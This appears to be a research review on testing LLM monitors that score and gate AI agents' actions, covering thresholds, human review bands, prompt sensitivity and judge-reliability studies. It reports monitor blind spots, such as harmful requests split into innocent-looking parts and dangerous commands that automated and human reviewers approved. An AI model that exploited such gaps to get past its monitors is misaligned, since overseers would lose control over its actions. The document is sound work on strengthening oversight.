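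Neither study used ratings written by a language model, so they are evidence about thresholds in general, not about risk scores. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* has closer evidence, from monitors that wrote suspicion scores from 1 to 10. It tested whether a monitor raised its first flag after an agent's first harmful step and before the harmful goal was complete. On harmful requests that a user had split into innocent-looking parts, the best Gemma monitor flagged within this window in 50% of sessions when the researchers chose the threshold using the test sessions. Choosing the threshold on separate sessions lowered the Gemma monitors' results by about 12 percentage points on average. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, so a gate would have interrupted the agent before it had done anything harmful.

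### Sending the middle to people

Instead of using one threshold, an operator can approve low scores, block very high ones and send the band in between to people. Suppose the monitor from the rare-harm example gives these scores:

| Score | Harmless actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 96,903 | 3 |
| 60–79 | 1,998 | 7 |
| 80–94 | 949 | 40 |
| 95 or above | 50 | 50 |

The effect of a review band depends on where it lies and how good the reviewers are. The next table compares perfect reviewers with ones who catch only 13.6% of the harmful actions, assuming that both approve every harmless action they review.

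| Rule | Actions to review | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions approved: perfect reviewers | Harmful actions approved: reviewers who catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 80 or above | 0 | 999 | 10 | 10 |
| Review 60–79, block 80 or above | 2,005 | 999 | 3 | 9 |
| Review 80–94, block 95 or above | 989 | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| Review 60–94, block 95 or above | 2,994 | 50 | 3 | 44 |

Reviewing actions scored from 60 to 79 can only reduce the number of harmful actions that get through, because the gate would otherwise approve every action in that range. But people would have to read 2,005 actions to catch at most seven harmful ones. Reviewing actions scored from 80 to 94 prevents many false blocks, but reviewers could approve harmful actions that the gate would have stopped. With the widest band, reviewers would have to catch at least 85% of the harmful actions they see to do as well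 as the single threshold. At five minutes each, the 2,994 reviews would take about 250 hours.

The 13.6% figure comes from Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission requests in a coding session. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

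People also added little to the automated check. Auto mode approved 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those.

Trained reviewers would probably do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had to get through many routine requests. A review band removes most of those requests, but only about one in 64 actions in the widest band is harmful, so reviewers could easily fall into the habit of approving everything.

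A review band can also grow until it includes every case. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that samples language models repeatedly and escalates a case when it can't reach a decision. With a limit of 10 or 50 samples, it escalated every case. With a limit of 100, it wrongly flagged 9.5% of safe texts, compared with 15.9% for a single model. However, the test was small, and the 95% intervals (3.7% to 22.1% and 7.9% to 29.4%) overlap widely.

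Software can do some of the reviewing instead. Auto mode's first check is quick and deliberately strict, and a slower second check re-examines only the actions the first one flags. On real traffic, the second check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But misses on real overeager actions rose from 6.6% to 17%, because the second check can wrongly clear a dangerous action but can't catch one that the first check approved.

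Auto-review and auto mode both return most denials to the agent, which can look for a safer way to do the task. They involve a person only if that fails. In OpenAI's snapshot, Codex stopped to ask the user about three of the 10,000 actions, while manual mode would have required approval for 720. This leaves people with very little to review, but they see only actions that the automated reviewer has denied, so they cannot catch the harmful ones it approves.

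## How can a monitor's scores be tested before a gate relies on them?

An operator can have a monitor score a saved set of cases before its scores block anything. If a second monitor scores those cases ten points higher, the gap could come from noise, a harsher model or a different prompt. A crossed design, in which every model scores every case under every prompt several times, separates these causes.

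### 3,600 scores from 200 cases

Suppose three models each score 200 agent actions three times under each of two prompts, and people have checked that the prompts mean the same thing. The test takes 3,600 calls (200 actions × 3 models × 3 repeats × 2 prompts). At the $0.42 per session that Apollo Research reported for Claude Opus 4.8, one model's 1,200 calls would cost about $500.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it isolates |
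|---|---|---|
| Three scores from identical calls | Case, model and prompt | Noise |
| Two models' average scores | Cases and prompts | Difference in harshness |
| One model's scores under the two prompts | Cases and model | Prompt sensitivity, after subtracting noise |

If two models rate the same cases with the same prompt, and one averages 38 and the other 45, the second is 7 points harsher on these cases. The gap can't come from differences in the cases or the prompt. If each model had used its own prompt, the wording could have caused part of the gap.

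The prompt comparison needs a correction for noise. Suppose identical calls to one model have an SD of 6 points (a variance of 36). For each action, the operator averages the three scores under each prompt, then subtracts the first prompt's average from the second's. Across the 200 actions, these differences have an SD of 7 points and a mean of 3, so the second prompt generally produces higher scores.

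The rest of the variation comes from both noise and wording. Noise alone would give the differences a variance of 36/3 + 36/3, or 24. The observed variance is 49, so the remaining 25 comes from the wording, which moves the scores of individual actions by about 5 points on top of the general shift. An operator who ran each prompt only once would have seen an SD of almost 10 and might have attributed all of it to the wording.

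Without repeated calls, the same 3,600 calls would cover 600 actions and estimate the general shift slightly more precisely, with a standard error of 0.40 points instead of 0.49. But that test couldn't separate noise from prompt sensitivity, and people would have to rate three times as many actions. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the calls for only some of the actions.

Comparing two prompts also tests only one rewording. Zhang's 12 prompts for a single judge produced very different harm rates, so a small gap between two prompts is weak evidence that a third would give the same scores.

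### A regression that includes the rater

Subtracting averages gets awkward when some raters score only some of the cases, as human raters usually do. In *Skewed Score* (2025), Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, propose a Bayesian regression that estimates the raters' habits together with whatever the researcher wants to measure. Their examples use simulated scores, so they show how the method works but are not evidence about real judges.

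In one example, a person and a language model both grade 100 answers from 1 to 10. Chatbot A wrote half of the answers and chatbot B the other half. The research question is which chatbot is better. The regression assumes that each grade reflects a position on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly:

position = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × chatbot

The grader variable is +1 for the model and −1 for the person, and the chatbot variable is +1 for A and −1 for B. The two graders therefore differ by 2β₁ and the two chatbots by 2β₂. Nine cut-offs divide the scale into the ten possible grades. If *c* is the cut-off between 7 and 8, then:

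P(grade of 8 or more) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(*c* − position)]

Suppose *c* is 1.5, β₀ is 0 and β₁ is −0.5. Averaged over the two chatbots, the position is 0.5 when the person grades and −0.5 when the model grades. The person would then give 8 or more 27% of the time, and the model 12% of the time.

The model is Bayesian, so the researcher starts with a broad guess about each effect and updates it using the grades, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect. The researcher also fits a simpler version without the grader effect and checks which version better predicts grades left out of the fit.

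With monitors, researchers might ask which of two agents takes riskier actions. If the harsher monitor had scored most of one agent's actions, that agent would look riskier on raw averages. The regression can separate the monitors' harshness from the agents' behaviour if both monitors scored some actions by both agents. Researchers can add terms to test whether a monitor is unusually lenient towards one agent or unusually harsh about certain cases.

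The regression can also explain poor agreement between graders. In another simulated example, Krippendorff's α was below zero, which suggests severe disagreement, but it was much higher after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's estimated harshness. Most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in harshness, which an operator can correct, rather than from noise.

Under one of the paper's suggestions, two graders count as practically equivalent if β₁ almost certainly lies between −0.18 and 0.18. That may be too loose for a gate, because at the edge of that range one monitor could block a borderline action 54% of the time and the other 46%.

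### Separating stability from agreement with people

The regression above gives every grader the same cut-offs, so harshness can only shift all of a grader's scores in one direction. It can't describe a judge that avoids both ends of the scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies a more flexible method from exam research, the graded response model, to ratings of text and image quality, not risk.

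Each judge rated the same items under four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The model assumes that an item has a single underlying quality, *q*, whichever version the judge saw:

P(score of *k* or more) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−*a*(*q* − *b*ₖ))]

Each version of the prompt has its own cut-offs, *b*ₖ, and its own sharpness, *a*. A sharper prompt separates items of similar quality more cleanly. For example, an item with a quality of 1 has a 62% chance of clearing a cut-off of 0.5 if *a* is 1, and an 88% chance if *a* is 4.

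The researchers first check whether the judge is stable, which requires no human ratings. They use two measures:

- **Prompt consistency:** they group the items by score and measure how much the estimated quality varies within each group. They do this for every version of the prompt, then divide the SD of the four results by their mean. A value of 0.10 or less passes.
- **Marginal reliability:** this is the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not uncertainty in the estimates. A value of 0.70 or more passes.

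They compare the judge with people only after that. One measure is the gap in quality between the items with the highest and lowest scores, relative to the same gap for human scores. The other is the distance between the judge's overall distribution of quality estimates and the human one.

The seven judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models. They rated 20 things in all, such as the coherence of a summary or the quality of an edited image. No judge passed both stability checks on everything it rated. GPT-4o passed both on six things, Gemini on three and Qwen3-30B on none.

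When rating images, every judge failed the prompt check but had a marginal reliability of at least 0.80. Every judge's marginal reliability was 0.53 or less when rating whether a chatbot's replies were understandable. Range restriction may explain the low reliability, since most of the replies were probably understandable and so varied little.

The paper reports that larger models were consistently less sensitive to the prompt when they rated text. Its detailed results don't support this for Qwen3, whose 235B model was more sensitive than its 30B model on seven of the 14 text ratings.

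In the comparison with people, the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored items was nearly always wider for the judges, by up to 4.4 times. This suggests that the judges reserved the highest and lowest scores for more extreme items than people did. The judges' scores for individual items correlated with human scores at about 0.2 to 0.5 on text and close to zero on images. The image judges could therefore rank items consistently even though their rankings were almost unrelated to human scores.

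Prompt consistency and the distance between distributions would both miss errors that matter to a gate. If a new wording lowered every score by one level without pushing any off the end of the scale, the groups would contain the same items and prompt consistency would look perfect. The cut-offs would reveal the shift, so an operator should inspect them as well. A monitor could also match the human distribution exactly while giving the scores to the wrong actions, and the distance between distributions would not detect this.

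The study also relied on a temperature of 0 to remove noise. Any remaining noise would be miscounted as prompt sensitivity. Repeated calls in a crossed design would prevent this error.

### A ready-made set of tests

An operator doesn't have to write every test from scratch. RAND, a research organisation, released an open-source tool in February 2026 that takes a judge and a set of cases and generates altered versions of the cases. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe six kinds of test:

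- **Reversal:** a language model rewrites a response so that the correct verdict changes.
- **Layout:** the words stay the same, but the blank lines, spaces or indentation change.
- **Wording and length:** the response becomes a paraphrase, or a longer or shorter version with the same content.
- **Repetition:** the judge scores identical copies.
- **Scale levels:** a language model writes new examples for each point on the scale.
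- **Agent records:** a language model edits the log of an agent's work to add a violation or remove one.

People can accept, correct or reject the altered cases before they go to the judge. Dev and colleagues released the tool under a licence that lets others reuse the code.

The researchers tried it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and two Claude models. The agent logs are the closest match to a monitor's work. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations added to the logs, while the other three judges each caught 14. Gemini wrongly flagged four of the 16 logs that should have passed, and the other judges flagged one each. With so few logs, Opus's true detection rate could plausibly be between 44% and 86%, so these results don't establish that it is worse at catching violations.

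People had to edit 14 of the 16 logs that were meant to contain violations, mainly because the safety training of the model rewriting them interfered. A similar problem might have affected the reversal test on two sets of harmful requests, FORTRESS and HarmBench. The judges matched the reversed label only 50% and 63% of the time, and the researchers had accepted those rewrites without edits.

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout hurt reliability more than changes in meaning or wording. The results for identical copies make this conclusion less convincing. The table gives the average share of verdicts or scores that matched the expected label. PERSUADE is a set of student essays, which the judges scored from 1 to 6.

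| Cases | Identical copies | Layout changed | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 83.3% | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| HarmBench | 68.2% | 55.6% | 71.7% |
| PERSUADE | 37.5% | 42.5% | 60.0% |

On the essays, the judges matched the label slightly more often after a change in layout than on identical copies. The test counts a score as a failure whenever it differs from the label, even if the judge would have given the original the same wrong score. A proper invariance test would compare the new score with the judge's own earlier scores. Most of the tests used only about ten cases, so several of the differences could be due to chance.

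Counting only exact matches also makes small errors look serious. When the judges scored new essays written for each level of the scale, they matched the intended score 58% to 77% of the time but were off by less than half a point on average.

### When more than one rating is defensible

All of these tests eventually need cases that people have rated, and people disagree. Some of the disagreement is carelessness, which more raters can average out. But a case can have several defensible ratings, and a single "correct" label hides the others. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy and show that it can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge.

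Guerdan and colleagues' main change is to ask each rater for a response set, meaning every option the rater considers reasonable. The usual method, forced choice, makes each rater pick only one.

In this invented example, ten people rate an agent's deletion of an old log folder. When they must choose one label, three choose "risky" and seven choose "safe", so the majority label is "safe". When they can choose both, three choose only "risky", three choose only "safe" and four choose both, so seven of the ten consider "risky" a reasonable answer. If the operator wants to block any action that at least half of the raters think could reasonably be called risky, a gate that relies on the forced-choice label will wrongly allow the deletion.

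The researchers also change the measure of agreement. For each option, they calculate the share of response sets that include it, then add up the squared differences between the judge's shares and the human shares. In the example, the human shares are 0.7 for "risky" and 0.7 for "safe".

| Monitor | Forced choice | Share including "risky" | Share including "safe" | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
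| A | Risky | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| B | Safe | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.45 |

Forced choice favours B, because its answer matches the majority label. Response sets favour A, which treated the case as ambiguous and came close to the share of human raters who accepted each answer. When they had to pick one answer, A and the four raters who accepted both picked different ones.

In the researchers' experiments, the usual validation methods sometimes selected a judge that performed 31% worse than the one their method selected. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, shows how much such results can depend on assumptions. The researchers tested five judges on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The raters had to choose a single answer, so the researchers had to assume how many of those who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted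 it.

With that share set at 30%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by ordinary agreement, but it made the same decision as the human raters about whether to block a comment 55% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first by the squared-error measure and matched the raters 79% of the time. Mistral Small, which neither measure ranked first, matched them 84% of the time. With the share set between 0% and 20%, Claude was the best choice and ranked first by ordinary agreement. Mistral Small ranked first by the squared-error measure, but it matched the raters only 6% to 52% of the time.

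An operator therefore needs real response sets for at least part of the sample. The researchers recommend collecting both kinds of answer on a small subset when response sets for every case would cost too much. They also suggest adding a clearly defined "maybe" option where possible. Using more raters per case also helps. In the researchers' simulations, decisions based on one person's rating differed from those of the whole population on 30% of items.

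Response sets suit short scales, because ticking every defensible number from 0 to 100 is impractical. On a long scale, each person could instead give the lowest and highest scores they could defend, though the study did not test this. If the gate's threshold falls inside most people's ranges, the case is a good candidate for human review, and neither blocking nor approving it should count as a clear error.

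### What a test report should state

Another operator can use the results only if the report describes the score, the sample and the threshold together. This table gives invented entries for a monitor that scores from 0 to 100 and a gate that blocks at 80.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the score | Severity of the harm the action could cause, regardless of permission, with scale anchors at 0, 50, 80 and 100 |
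| Range of risk in the sample | 60 harmful, 80 borderline but acceptable and 60 routine actions, plus 2,000 harmless actions from ordinary traffic |
| Repeatability | SD of 6 points between identical calls; 18 of the 200 selected actions scored on both sides of 80 |
| Harshness against people | 4 points below the average of five people overall, and 9 points below it on actions they scored above 70 |
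| Invariance tests | An equivalent prompt raised scores by 3 points and changed 8 of 200 decisions; a relevant new fact changed 45 of the 50 decisions it should have |
| Errors at the threshold | Approved 9 of 60 harmful actions (15%, 95% interval 8% to 26%) and blocked 14 of 2,000 harmless ones (0.7%, interval 0.4% to 1.2%) |

If the score were a probability, the report would also need calibration measures based on known outcomes. The error rates should come from cases that the operator did not use to choose the threshold. The operator should also work out what those rates imply for the expected traffic. For example, if one action in 1,000 were harmful, only about 11% of blocks would be correct at the error rates in the table.

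The harshness entry gives a separate figure for high scores, because an overall average can hide leniency about the most dangerous actions.

The report should also give the exact model version, prompt, temperature and reasoning setting, and count failed calls separately. Yang and colleagues define a judge's reliability to include unreadable replies and how the software handles them. Dev and colleagues found a different failure, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning often conflicted with the score it returned on agent records, and they replaced that model with Opus 4.5 for the test.

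If the individual scores are published with the report, an operator with a different threshold can calculate the errors for their own gate. The same cases can serve as the fixed set for rescoring after an update.
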